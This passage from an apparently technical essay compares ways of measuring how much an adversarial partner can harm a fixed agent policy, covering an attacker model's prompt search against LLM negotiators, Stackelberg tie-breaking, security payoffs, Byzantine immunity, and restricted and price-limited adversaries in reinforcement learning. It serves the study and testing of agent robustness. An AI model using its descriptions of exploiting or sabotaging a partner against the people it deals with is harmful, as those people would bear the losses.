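Wang and colleagues rank nothing by the targets' losses, but their figures make it possible to compare the two measures. Every closed deal in ultimatum bargaining leaves a total surplus of 40, and every failed deal leaves zero. With an even split, (20, 20), as the reference outcome, the results after the search are:

| Target | Total surplus | Partner gain (G) | Own loss (L) | Destroyed value (D) |
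|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40 | 45.00 | 45.00 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 44.45 | 44.45 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 40 | 37.85 | 37.85 | 0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 40 | 35.25 | 35.25 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40 | 22.40 | 22.40 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 19.10 | 33.10 | 14 |

Every deal with the first five targets closed, so the game was constant-sum in practice and whatever the attacker gained, the target lost. GPT-5.2 is the exception. It gave the attacker the least, so it is the most robust of the six by partner gain, but it ranks second by own loss, well behind Kimi-K2.

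The total of 26 implies that 65% of GPT-5.2's deals closed, which is exactly 13 of the 20. In those deals the attacker would have averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues report attacker and target surpluses separately and don't state that both come from the same episodes. However, it would be a remarkable coincidence for five pairs of averages from different episodes to add up to exactly 40. The spread of the results fits too. Thirteen deals at about 60 and seven failures would give a 95% confidence interval for the attacker's average of roughly 25.3 to 52.9. The published interval is 25.28 to 52.92. (Its label describes it as an interval for the attacker's increase, but it is centred on the attacker's surplus after the search.)

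An exploiter can destroy value in this way without wanting to. Suppose that it demands a surplus of x and that the agent accepts with probability q. If the agent refuses, both players get zero. Then:

- G = qx − 20
- L = 20 − q(40 − x)
- D = 40(1 − q)

The exploiter chooses x to maximise qx, its average payoff. Asking for more makes refusal more likely, but the risk is worth taking as long as the average rises. With x at about 60 and q at 0.65, the exploiter averages 39, almost twice what it would get from a guaranteed even split. The two players together lose 14 units from failed deals, and the exploiter accepts its share of that loss in return for what it gains when deals close.

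On the same terms, refusing less often would have increased GPT-5.2's own loss. An accepted deal left it about 40 units worse off than an even split, while a failed deal left it 20 worse off. Accepting all 20 deals would have raised its own loss from 33.10 to about 40, even though it would have reduced destroyed value to zero. Destroyed value helps explain why L and G differ, but an agent can reduce it by giving in to its partner.

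The gap between gain and loss can be much wider. In the game Trust-and-Split, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained cooperative models on the players' combined reward and greedy models on each player's own reward. Two cooperative models playing each other earned 49.9 each per round. When a cooperative model played a greedy one, it earned 17.5 and the greedy model earned 50.6. Relative to mutual cooperation, G is 0.7, L is 32.4 and D is 31.7. The greedy model had learned to claim every coin, including those worth ten times as much to the other player. It had trained against other greedy models, so a partner trained against the cooperative one might have gained more.

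In the auction, the partner's gain can exceed the agent's loss. Suppose that both bidders would normally bid 20, so that each wins half the time and averages a surplus of 5. If the attacker talks the target into bidding 0 and wins with a bid of 1, it earns 29 and the target earns nothing. The partner's gain is then 24, the agent's loss is 5 and destroyed value is −19. The 19 units are a transfer from the auctioneer, who receives 1 instead of 20 and is left out of a two-player calculation. An evaluator who used the attacker's extra profit to measure harm to the target would overstate that harm almost fivefold.

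### When several replies pay equally well

An exploiter may have more than one best response. Suppose the supplier in the buyer's example, facing policy 1, can overcharge for good parts, which gives (4, 8), or charge a little less for bad ones, which gives (1, 8). It earns 8 either way, so G is 2. The buyer's own loss is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, and the supplier's payoffs don't determine which will happen.

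In a constant-sum game this problem can't arise, because replies that are worth the same to the partner are also worth the same to the agent. In a general-sum game, the evaluator needs a rule for breaking ties. The usual rules come from the study of Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it before responding. An agent with a fixed policy is in the leader's position. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, set out the two conventions:

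- Under favourable tie-breaking, the follower chooses the best response that is best for the leader. The result, when the leader has also chosen its policy optimally, is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.
- Under unfavourable tie-breaking, the follower chooses the best response that is worst for the leader. The corresponding result is a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

Policy 1's own loss is 2 under the favourable rule and 5 under the unfavourable rule. A cautious measure uses the unfavourable rule. The general-sum measure described earlier breaks ties in the agent's favour, so it would give policy 1 a score of 4, even though a supplier that earns just as much for itself could leave the buyer with 1.

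The favourable rule is nevertheless more common, and there is a reasonable argument for it. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) acknowledges that the rule may seem implausible, since the follower cares only about its own payoff, but argues that the leader can always change its policy by a tiny amount so that the follower strictly prefers the response the leader wants.

In a constructed example, a buyer inspects deliveries with probability q, and each inspection costs it 2. An honest delivery is worth 6 to the buyer and earns the supplier 2. A fake delivery is worth nothing to the buyer and earns the supplier 4, or nothing if the buyer inspects it. Faking therefore earns the supplier 4(1 − q) on average, which equals the 2 from honesty when q is 0.5. At that point the buyer averages 5 if the supplier is honest and −1 if it cheats. By raising q to 0.51, the buyer makes honesty strictly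 more profitable and still averages 4.98, so a designer choosing the inspection policy can assume that the supplier breaks ties in the buyer's favour and lose almost nothing by it.

That defence doesn't help an evaluator, because the policy under test is fixed. If it inspects exactly half the time, the supplier is indifferent and the buyer's result may be −1. Ties are also not rare among carefully optimised policies. Inspections cost money, so a buyer who expects ties to go its way will inspect as little as it can without making cheating more profitable than honesty, and at that rate the supplier is indifferent. Bulinski and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal policy is unique, and either it involves no randomisation and the follower has a single best response,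 or it is randomised and the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off.

They also show that the gap is seldom negligible. When the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the chance that the optimal policy is randomised and the gap is no more than Δ is at most roughly proportional to Δ/W. The gap may still be modest in a particular game. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) calls the gap a "tie tax" and measures it in a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender's payoff is −77.55 when the attacker breaks ties favourably and can fall to −78.87 when the attacker breaks them adversarially.

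In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) assume that several followers may settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the leader. With a single follower, they think it could be reasonable to expect it to break ties in the leader's favour, since it loses nothing by doing so. That is a fair guess about a friendly supplier, but a poor basis for a robustness test, because an indifferent supplier also loses nothing by delivering bad parts.

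A search usually returns only one best response, without showing whether others exist. Two runs might therefore give the same G and very different values of L. To apply the unfavourable rule, an evaluator can run a second search for the lowest agent payoff among partner policies that earn as much as the one found first. Payoffs estimated from a limited number of episodes are noisy, so the second search needs some tolerance, which also admits partners that give up a little of their own payoff to harm the agent. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) includes such partners by design.

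### What the search can miss

A search can report only the best partner it finds, so its estimate of G is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Timbers and colleagues measured this shortfall on simple two-player poker policies whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Against a policy that always calls, their method found only 69% of the true exploitability. An older method, which looks a short way ahead and uses a rule of thumb about poker, found 99% against that policy but only 65% against one that plays at random. Neither method was better against every policy, and running only one would not have shown which policies' exploitability it had underestimated.

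A search can also fail completely. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' method learned to exploit a program saved early in its training, after 50,000 batches of games, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that the partner never won a game against the later versions and so had no successes to learn from. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the later versions were hard to exploit. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to Wang and colleagues' search, which tried a few dozen prompts with one attacker model. Their figures for G show what that attacker could get, and a longer search or a better negotiator might get more.

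In a zero-sum game, a lower bound on the partner's gain is also a lower bound on the agent's loss. This isn't true in general-sum games, where a better exploiter may do less damage. Against GPT-5.2, the attacker averaged 39.10 by making demands that failed about a third of the time, and GPT-5.2 averaged −13.10. If a longer search had found a way to close every deal with a surplus of 40 for the attacker and zero for GPT-5.2, it would have selected that tactic because the attacker would have earned slightly more. GPT-5.2's own loss would have fallen from 33.10 to 20.

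Something similar can happen during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products from a fixed seller. Its reward was the share of the available surplus it captured, and a failed negotiation earned nothing. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open with much lower offers. From about round 12 to round 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock, which left the seller with nothing as well. Later it learned to support low offers with persuasion, and deals became more frequent again. An evaluator who stopped the search at round 15 would have found a partner that was less profitable than the final one but destroyed more value through failed deals. The software also limited the seller's losses by blocking any sale below the seller's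 cost. Wang and colleagues had no such safeguard, and their targets' worst losses came from accepting deals they should have refused.

Even a perfect search for the partner's highest payoff will miss harm that doesn't raise that payoff. In the buyer's example, policy 2 has an own loss of 1 under the exploiter, and searching on the supplier's payoff would never reveal that sabotage could cause the buyer a loss of 11. The reciprocating agents in Trust-and-Split are a measured case. A partner trained on its own reward learned to cooperate with them, so they look safe by this test. But they averaged only 26.2 per round against greedy models that had trained elsewhere, compared with 41.6 when they played each other. The greedy models averaged 30.0. If the reference outcome is the reciprocators playing each other, L is 15.4 and G is −11.6. A partner that played greedily would get a higher payoff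 by cooperating, so training on its own payoff would lead it away from the damaging behaviour.

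## A partner that minimises the agent's payoff

To find harm that an exploiter does not cause, an evaluator can run the same search with a spiteful adversary, which ignores its own payoff. The search holds the agent's policy π fixed and looks for the partner policy φ that minimises the agent's average payoff, a(φ, π).

If the partner minimises the agent's payoff, the evaluator doesn't need to know the partner's payoffs. Ties between replies no longer matter, because replies that are equally bad for the agent give the same own loss. Apart from sampling error, a longer search can only raise the estimate of L, whereas a better exploiter may do less damage than a worse one. But in a cooperative task, the worst partner may do so much harm that the evaluator can't tell a good agent from a useless one.

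### The security payoff

A policy's worst case is the lowest payoff that any partner can leave the agent with. The security payoff, or maximin value, is the highest worst case among the agent's policies, so it is the most the agent can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. Formally, the security payoff is v = max_π min_φ a(φ, π). The minimising partner knows the agent's policy, including the probabilities of any random choices, but not their outcomes.

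Suppose that two friends would like to spend the evening together, but the agent prefers the concert and the partner prefers the film:

| | Partner at the concert | Partner at the film |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at the concert | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Agent at the film | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

If the agent always goes to the concert, its worst-case payoff is 0, because a spiteful partner will go to the film. Always going to the film also has a worst case of 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose, it averages 1 when the partner goes to the concert and 0.5 when the partner goes to the film, so its worst-case average is 0.5.

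Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the best probabilities for any finite payoff table. Let aᵢⱼ be the agent's payoff when it plays row i and the partner plays column j, and let xᵢ be the probability that the agent plays row i. The programme is:

- Maximise v
- subject to Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j,
- with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

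Each column contributes one inequality, which requires the agent to average at least v when the partner plays that column. In the example, let x be the probability that the agent goes to the concert. The inequalities are 2x ≥ v and 1 − x ≥ v. Since 2x rises with x and 1 − x falls, v is highest where the two are equal, at x = 1/3 and v = 2/3. The agent goes to its favourite event only a third of the time because, if it went more often, a spiteful friend could hold its average below 2/3 by going to the film.

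No policy can guarantee more than 2/3. If the partner goes to the concert with probability 1/3, the agent averages 2/3 whether it goes to the concert (2 × 1/3) or the film (1 × 2/3).

This calculation doesn't use the partner's own payoffs, so the agent's security payoff would still be 2/3 if the partner hated films. The lecture slides *Minmax and Maxmin* (2007) use this fact in a method that replaces the partner's payoffs with the negatives of the agent's, solves the resulting zero-sum game, and uses the agent's equilibrium policy from that game in the original one.

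Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) note that when an agent can assume nothing about its opponent, any policy other than a maximin one risks a payoff below the maximin value. But a maximin policy can do badly against a partner that is merely greedy. In the earlier example of the buyer, inspections cost 2 and never turn a fake delivery into a real one, so a buyer who expects fakes regardless should never inspect. This maximin policy guarantees a payoff of 0, while inspecting 51% of deliveries has a worst case of −1.02. However, a greedy supplier will be honest with a buyer who inspects 51% of deliveries, leaving it with 4.98, and will cheat one who never inspects, leaving it with 0.

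### How much of the loss is the policy's fault

The security payoff belongs to the game, while the worst case belongs to a particular policy. An evaluator can use both to divide the own loss that a spiteful adversary inflicts. If m is the policy's worst case and a₀ is the agent's reference payoff, then:

L = (a₀ − v) + (v − m)

No policy could guarantee to avoid the loss a₀ − v. The rest, v − m, is the extra loss that comes from using this policy instead of a maximin one. The division looks like this for some of the policies discussed so far:

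| Policy | a₀ | v | m | L | a₀ − v | v − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's policy 1 | 6 | −2 | −2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Buyer's policy 2 | 6 | −2 | −5 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Buyer's policy 3 | 6 | −2 | −4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat over 100 rounds | 300 | 100 | 99 | 201 | 200 | 1 |

Against a partner that always defects, no policy can score more than 100. Tit-for-tat scores 99, so only 1 point of its 201-point loss comes from cooperating on the first move.

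Timbers and colleagues measure exploitability in zero-sum games relative to the game value, which is also the security payoff. The baseline a₀ therefore equals v, and their measure includes only the loss that a better policy could have prevented. General-sum evaluations often use a cooperative outcome as the baseline instead, so unavoidable loss can make up most of the total.

### Byzantine faults and immunity

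For decades, engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers must act together over a network, have planned for the worst partner. A computer with a Byzantine fault may do anything, such as stop responding, send nonsense, or send different messages to different machines. The name comes from a story about an army, which Halpern (2008) uses in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* to explain the problem. One of n soldiers is the general, who wants either to attack or to retreat. Up to t of the soldiers, possibly including the general, are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, it must be the general's.

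With three soldiers, one of them a traitor, this is impossible unless the soldiers can sign their messages. Suppose that a loyal soldier hears "attack" from the general, and the third soldier reports that the general said "retreat". One of them is lying, but the loyal soldier can't tell which. Without signatures, a solution requires more than two thirds of the soldiers to be loyal.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) combines game theory with the traditional approach in distributed computing, which divides players into "good guys", who follow the protocol, and "bad guys", who do all they can to make it fail. A set of recommended policies, one for each player, is *k-resilient* if no member of a group of up to k players gains when the group departs from it. The set is *t-immune* if none of the remaining players loses when up to t players depart from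 it in any way. If σ is the set of recommended policies, T is the group that departs and τ is whatever its members do instead, immunity requires uᵢ(σ₋ₜ, τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every player i outside T, where uᵢ is player i's payoff and σ₋ₜ is the recommended play of everyone outside T. *TRAP* (2021), which designs a protocol for both selfish and faulty machines, treats immunity as equivalent to Byzantine fault tolerance.

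For two players, with the recommended play as the reference outcome, resilience to a single departure means that the partner's gain G is never positive, and immunity means that the agent's own loss L is never positive. Halpern gives an example that is resilient but not immune. If n people all stay at a bargaining table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so the arrangement is resilient to groups of any size. But if one of 100 people leaves, that person loses 1 and the other 99 lose a total of 198.

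Immunity also covers unexpected behaviour that isn't malicious. Abraham and colleagues give the example of generosity in file-sharing networks, where users gain nothing by sharing files, and sharing uses bandwidth and may lead to a lawsuit. Yet on the Gnutella network, the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses, while almost 70% of users shared nothing. Abraham and colleagues also restate immunity as a game in which nature first chooses up to t players and changes their payoffs arbitrarily. A designer who thinks arbitrary changes are too pessimistic can limit them, for example by allowing only ordinary users and altruists.

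A system that survives saboteurs may still fail when its members are selfish. *A Theory of BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, shows that a broadcast protocol built to withstand Byzantine machines is not a Nash equilibrium, so a selfish machine could gain by departing from it. A designer may therefore want both resilience to selfish players and immunity to faulty ones. Halpern notes that a solution with both does not exist in general. But if n players could achieve one with a trusted mediator, they can achieve the same result by exchanging messages, provided that n is greater than 3k + 3t, where k is the number of selfish players and t the number of faulty ones. Tolerating one of each in this way takes at least seven players.

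Immunity is much harder to achieve with only two players. It requires that no partner can push the agent below its payoff from the recommended play, so that payoff must be the agent's worst case. No worst case can exceed the security payoff, which is the most the agent can guarantee itself. So if working together gives the agent more than its security payoff, no pair of policies that achieves this is immune. Byzantine protocols avoid the problem by having enough loyal machines to make up for the faulty ones, but a task that needs both of two players has no spare player to make up for a faulty one.

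### Treating every attack as a zero-sum game

Gleave and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning's standard attack on a fixed policy, using simulated robots. They trained the attacker to maximise its own reward, but later papers describe the same attack as minimising the victim's reward. The two objectives are equivalent in a game with one winner and one loser, but they lead to opposite attacks when both players win or lose together.

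In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) extend the second version to any two agents, whether their relationship is cooperative, competitive or mixed. An attacker takes control of one agent, as someone might use a commercial drone to interfere with an air traffic control radar. Since the attacker wants only to lower the other agent's reward, they model the situation as a zero-sum game whatever the relationship was before. They score each policy by its worst case and try to train the one with the best score. They argue that retraining against one attacker isn't enough, because it can leave the agent weaker against others.

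They also consider an attacker with partial control, which chooses the partner's action with probability ε at each step and otherwise lets the partner follow its normal policy. If the agent earns between 0 and 1 per step and discounts the future by γ, Liu and colleagues prove that the attack can change the agent's total reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the limit is 2 out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99 and the same ε, the limit is 200, which guarantees nothing because the agent could earn at most 100. Partial control restricts how often the attacker can act, but it doesn't limit how much of the partner's payoff the attacker will sacrifice when it does.

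Assuming that the partner minimises the agent's payoff is reasonable for a hijacked drone, since the hijacker doesn't care about the drone's original mission. The experiments include a simplified poker game and sumo wrestling between simulated robots. In games like these, an attacker that refuses to play loses, so it has to find a weakness in the agent, whereas in a cooperative task it can minimise the agent's payoff just by refusing to play.

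### Self-sabotage

The problem is easiest to see in a small game from Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. The agent chooses a row, the partner chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The players need to coordinate on A with C or on B with D. Column E ruins the task for both of them. A spiteful adversary always plays E, because the agent then gets −1 whatever it does.

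With x as the probability of A, the linear programme has the constraints x ≥ v, 1 − x ≥ v and −1 ≥ v. The last constraint alone sets the security payoff at −1, and every value of x achieves it. An agent that always plays A, one that always plays B and one that tosses a coin therefore get the same score. In the division above, v − m is zero for every policy. The test measures only how much damage a saboteur can do to the task and gives no information about the agents.

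Lauffer and colleagues call this behaviour self-sabotage. The adversary acts against its own interests in the underlying game because its training objective rewards only the agent's failure. When the players share every payoff, the partner loses whatever the agent loses, so G is always −L. The exploiter and the spiteful adversary therefore have opposite objectives in these games, although they play identically in poker.

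The same thing happens in larger tasks. In Lauffer and colleagues' version of STORM, a simulated grid world, two players collect red and green coins and then meet. The program draws one coin at random from each player's collection, and both players score 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. A spiteful adversary learns to collect no coins, so every agent scores zero. In *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, it learns to stand in front of the plate dispenser.

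Self-sabotage also interferes with training, because an agent whose partner never cooperates can't affect its own score and so has nothing to learn from. It can also mislead researchers who want a variety of partners. One method, adversarial diversity, trains pairs of cooks to score well with each other and badly with everyone else, in the hope that they will find different ways of working. In a cramped *Overcooked* kitchen, cooks trained this way scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The low score came from blocking the plates whenever they met an unfamiliar partner, though it could be mistaken for a sign that they had learned incompatible methods. When Lauffer and colleagues prevented self-sabotage, the cooks scored 240 with everyone, because that kitchen offers very little room for incompatible methods.

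### Requiring the adversary to be rational towards someone

Lauffer and colleagues solve this by restricting which policies the adversary may use. The adversary still tries to minimise the agent's payoff, but its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a player in the agent's position could follow. That policy need not be the one the tested agent follows.

In the small game, C is the best response to a player who chooses A, and D is the best response to a player who chooses B. E is never a best response, because it gives the player who chooses it −1 while C and D never give less than 0, so the restriction rules it out. Against an agent that always plays A, the adversary now plays D, and both get 0. This result is useful because the agent could have done better by sometimes playing B. Without column E, the constraints are x ≥ v and 1 − x ≥ v, and the agent's best guarantee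 is 0.5, which it gets by choosing A and B with equal probability.

A computer can't directly check whether a neural network's policy is a best response to some imaginable partner. Lauffer and colleagues work around this by adding a player, the manipulator, which takes the agent's place in a separate copy of the game. The adversary tries to maximise its own payoff with the manipulator, and only the manipulator aims to harm the agent. In the small game, the manipulator can play B. The adversary then learns to play D, and an agent that always plays A gets 0.

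Each round of training has five steps:

1. Make a temporary copy of the adversary.
2. Let the copy learn for a few steps by playing with the manipulator and trying to raise its own score.
3. Play the updated copy with the agent and record the agent's score.
4. Adjust the manipulator so that the lessons it teaches would have made the agent's score lower. This requires calculating how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have changed what the copy learned.
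5. Let the real adversary learn from the adjusted manipulator.

At the end, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary. They include some practice games with the agent in the adversary's training, with a weight of 0.15 in STORM and 0.1 in *Overcooked*. Otherwise the adversary might play badly with the agent only because it had never trained with a similar partner. The adversary is trained to score well in these games, so too much practice would cancel the manipulator's influence.

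In the cramped kitchen, an agent trained by self-play, meaning with copies of itself, scored 240 with its usual partner. The restricted adversary reduced this to 4.6 (zero, according to the project's web page) by walking anticlockwise around the kitchen when the agent expected both cooks to go clockwise. Going anticlockwise works well with a partner who does the same, so the agent has a real weakness that further training could fix.

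Lauffer and colleagues also tested agents in a version of STORM where players can't see each other's positions. They used two restricted attacks. One minimises the agent's score. The other maximises the agent's regret, which is how much less the agent scores with the adversary than a third player trained to work with that adversary. An adversary that refuses to cooperate with anyone causes no regret, since the third player would score zero too.

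| How the agent was trained | Score in training | Unrestricted attack | Restricted attack on score | Restricted attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Restricted diversity training | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Restricted regret training | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Restricted adversarial training | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Unrestricted adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

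Every agent scores zero under the unrestricted attack. If the reference payoff is the training score, agents that scored higher in training therefore have a larger own loss. The self-play agent loses 0.98, while the agent in the last row loses nothing because it never learned the task. Own loss thus makes that agent appear to be the most robust of the five.

The restricted regret attack gives a much more useful comparison. The self-play agent loses 0.82, while the agent trained against restricted regret attacks loses 0.09. That agent gave up just 0.05 of its training score in return.

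The same table shows that the search can be unreliable. The attack on score left the self-play agent with 0.96, which would make it look almost invulnerable, but another adversary under the same restriction brought it down to 0.16. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the attack on score finds weaknesses inconsistently. They also have no proof that their training method always produces a rational adversary.

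### What the restriction allows and what it excludes

In a zero-sum game, the restriction changes nothing. The reply that minimises the agent's payoff also maximises the partner's, so it is a best response to the agent itself and satisfies the restriction. Lauffer and colleagues' method therefore generalises the ordinary attack.

In general-sum games, the restricted adversary differs from both the exploiter and the spiteful adversary. An exploiter must play a best response to the agent under test. The restricted adversary must play a best response to some policy, which need not be the agent's, and the spiteful adversary may play any policy. Each set of allowed policies contains the one before, so the restricted adversary does at least as much damage as an exploiter that breaks ties against the agent, and no more than the spiteful adversary, with the exact amount depending on the game.

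In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on. Lauffer and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Partner swerves | Partner drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Agent drives on | (1, −1) | (−10, −10) |

Driving on always hurts the agent more than swerving does, and it is the best response to a player who swerves, so the restricted adversary always drives on, just like the spiteful one. It does this even against an agent that also drives on, where the best response is to swerve, as an exploiter would. Compared with the adversary swerving, the crash lowers the agent's payoff by 11 and the adversary's by 9.

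In the buyer's example, overcharging is the supplier's best response to all three of the buyer's policies, so a restricted supplier can only overcharge. The buyer's losses are then 2, 1 and 5, the same as under the exploiter. Switching from overcharging to cheap sabotage against policy 1 would lower the supplier's payoff from 8 to 5 and the buyer's from 4 to 0, but the restriction forbids it. In chicken, the same restriction lets the adversary give up 9, because it allows any policy that would be optimal with some agent, however much payoff the adversary loses by using it against this one.

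This makes the rule sensitive to small differences in payoff. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' examples, both players again receive the number in the cell:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E is always the partner's best choice, so the restricted adversary has to play it, and every agent gets the full payoff of 1. But suppose a real partner expects the agent to play B and settles for 0.9 by choosing D. If the agent plays A, both get nothing. A partner who is slightly careless and slightly misinformed can therefore do serious damage that the restricted test can't detect.

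Ties create a loophole in the opposite direction. If a player in STORM collects no coins, its partner scores zero whatever it does, so every policy is a best response to that player, including collecting no coins. Read literally, the definition therefore permits the sabotage it was meant to prevent. The training method avoids this in practice, because a manipulator that collects no coins gives the adversary no reward to learn from, and training with the agent still rewards cooperation. A stricter definition could require a best response to a player who takes every available action with at least a small probability. Such a player would sometimes have coins, so refusing to collect any would no longer be optimal.

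The restriction also excludes real saboteurs, whether malicious or broken. A robot cook that breaks down in front of the plate dispenser does the same harm as the spiteful adversary. Leaving such a partner out of the test loses little if the agent can do nothing about it, but often the agent has an alternative. Suppose that in the first of Lauffer and colleagues' games, the agent can also work alone. It then gets 0.3 whatever the partner does, while the partner gets −1 for sabotage and 0 otherwise. Sabotage is still never a best response, so the restricted test excludes it. By that test, tossing a coin between A and B is the best policy, with a worst case of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for working alone. Against a saboteur, however, the coin-tosser gets −1 and the agent that works alone still gets 0.3. Here the unrestricted attack does distinguish between the policies, and it reveals an avoidable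 loss of 1.3.

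## Partners that do harm only up to a price

The restricted adversary of Lauffer and colleagues has no consistent limit on how much of its own payoff it will give up per point of harm. In chicken, it gives up 9 to cut the agent's payoff by 11, but it won't give up 3 to cut the buyer's payoff by 4, even though it would lose slightly less per point of harm.

Real partners usually care how much they lose by doing harm. A supplier with a grudge might accept a smaller profit to spoil a delivery, but most wouldn't bankrupt themselves to do it. An evaluator can model such a partner by setting a limit on how much of its own payoff it will give up, either per unit of harm or in total. Raising either limit from zero gradually turns an exploiter into a spiteful adversary.

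### A price for each unit of harm

A partner's harm weight, w, is the most it will give up of its own payoff, p, to cut the agent's payoff, a, by one unit, so it maximises p − w·a. When w is zero, the partner is an exploiter and maximises only its own payoff. As w grows, it puts less weight on its own payoff relative to harming the agent. A partner with a negative w will give up some of its own payoff to raise the agent's, and at w = −1 it maximises the sum of the two payoffs.

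Here are the supplier's options when the buyer uses policy 1:

| Supplier's choice | Payoffs | p − w·a | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal fairly | (6, 6) | 6 − 6w | 3 | 0 | −12 |
| Overcharge | (4, 8) | 8 − 4w | **6** | 4 | −4 |
| Sabotage cheaply | (0, 5) | 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| Sabotage at any cost | (−2, 0) | 2w | 1 | 2 | **6** |

Overcharging is best for the supplier until w = 0.75, where 8 − 4w falls to 5. Cheap sabotage is then best until w = 2.5, where 2w reaches 5. Above that, the supplier sabotages at any cost. The buyer loses 2 in the first range, 6 in the second and 8 in the third.

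A partner with w = 1 maximises its lead over the agent, as an ordinary competitor might, and this is enough to destroy value. The supplier would finish 4 ahead by overcharging (8 against the buyer's 4) but 5 ahead by sabotaging cheaply (5 against 0), so it sabotages. It earns 5 instead of the 6 it would have earned honestly, so G is −1, L is 6 and D is 7.

The buyer's other policies have different thresholds. Against policy 2, the supplier switches to cheap sabotage at w = 0.5 and to sabotage at any cost at w = 1.5. Against policy 3, it goes straight from overcharging to sabotage at any cost, at w = 1.3. The buyer's own loss therefore depends on w as follows:

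| | w = 0.25 | w = 0.6 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2 | **2** | 6 | **6** | **8** |
| Policy 2 | **1** | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Policy 3 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 10 | 10 |

Each policy is the most robust for some value of w, and policy 1 ranks first, then falls behind, then ranks first again as w changes. Testing only the exploiter and the spiteful adversary would not show that policy 3 is the best choice against a supplier that wants to come out ahead.

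The jumps can be much larger. Tit-for-tat repeats its partner's last move, so a partner can never finish more than 5 points ahead of it in the prisoner's dilemma. Over 100 rounds, a partner that defects only in the last round finishes 302 to 297, and one that always defects finishes 104 to 99. Both strategies put the partner 5 points ahead, so a partner with w = 1 is indifferent between them. Compared with full cooperation, the agent loses 3 points over the whole match if w is slightly below 1 and 201 if w is slightly above 1.

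When the players share every payoff, p equals a and the objective becomes (1 − w)a. The partner then cooperates as well as it can if w is below 1 and wrecks the task if w is above 1. No choice of w produces anything in between, so a weighted objective doesn't solve the problem of self-sabotage in cooperative tasks.

### Attackers trained to come out ahead

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained attackers to maximise their own expected total reward minus the victim's (w = 1). Gleave and colleagues' attacker had maximised only its own reward, which reliably hurts the victim only if one player's gain is the other's loss. Guo and colleagues point out that the rewards in most competitive games are not exactly zero-sum. Both players may get the same reward for a draw, and the software often gives intermediate rewards, for example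 for collecting resources. Subtracting the victim's reward means that the attacker also has to know the victim's rewards during training.

The new objective made the most difference in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. An attacker trained on its own reward won 31% of matches against a fixed victim, while one trained on the difference between its own reward and the victim's won 98%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the game's intermediate rewards, which an attacker can collect with little effect on its opponent.

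In a sumo match between two simulated four-legged robots, neither attacker found a good way to win. The attacker trained on its own reward stood still. The attacker trained on the difference learned to jump to the ground, because the match counts as a draw when a player falls without touching its opponent. It won or drew about 88% of its matches.

A simple scoring rule shows how the two objectives could lead to such different behaviour. Suppose a win is worth 1, and a loss or a draw is worth −1. An attacker that can't win gets −1 whatever it does, so its own reward gives it no reason to force a draw. But forcing a draw instead of losing lowers the victim's reward from 1 to −1, so the attacker's reward minus the victim's rises from −2 to 0.

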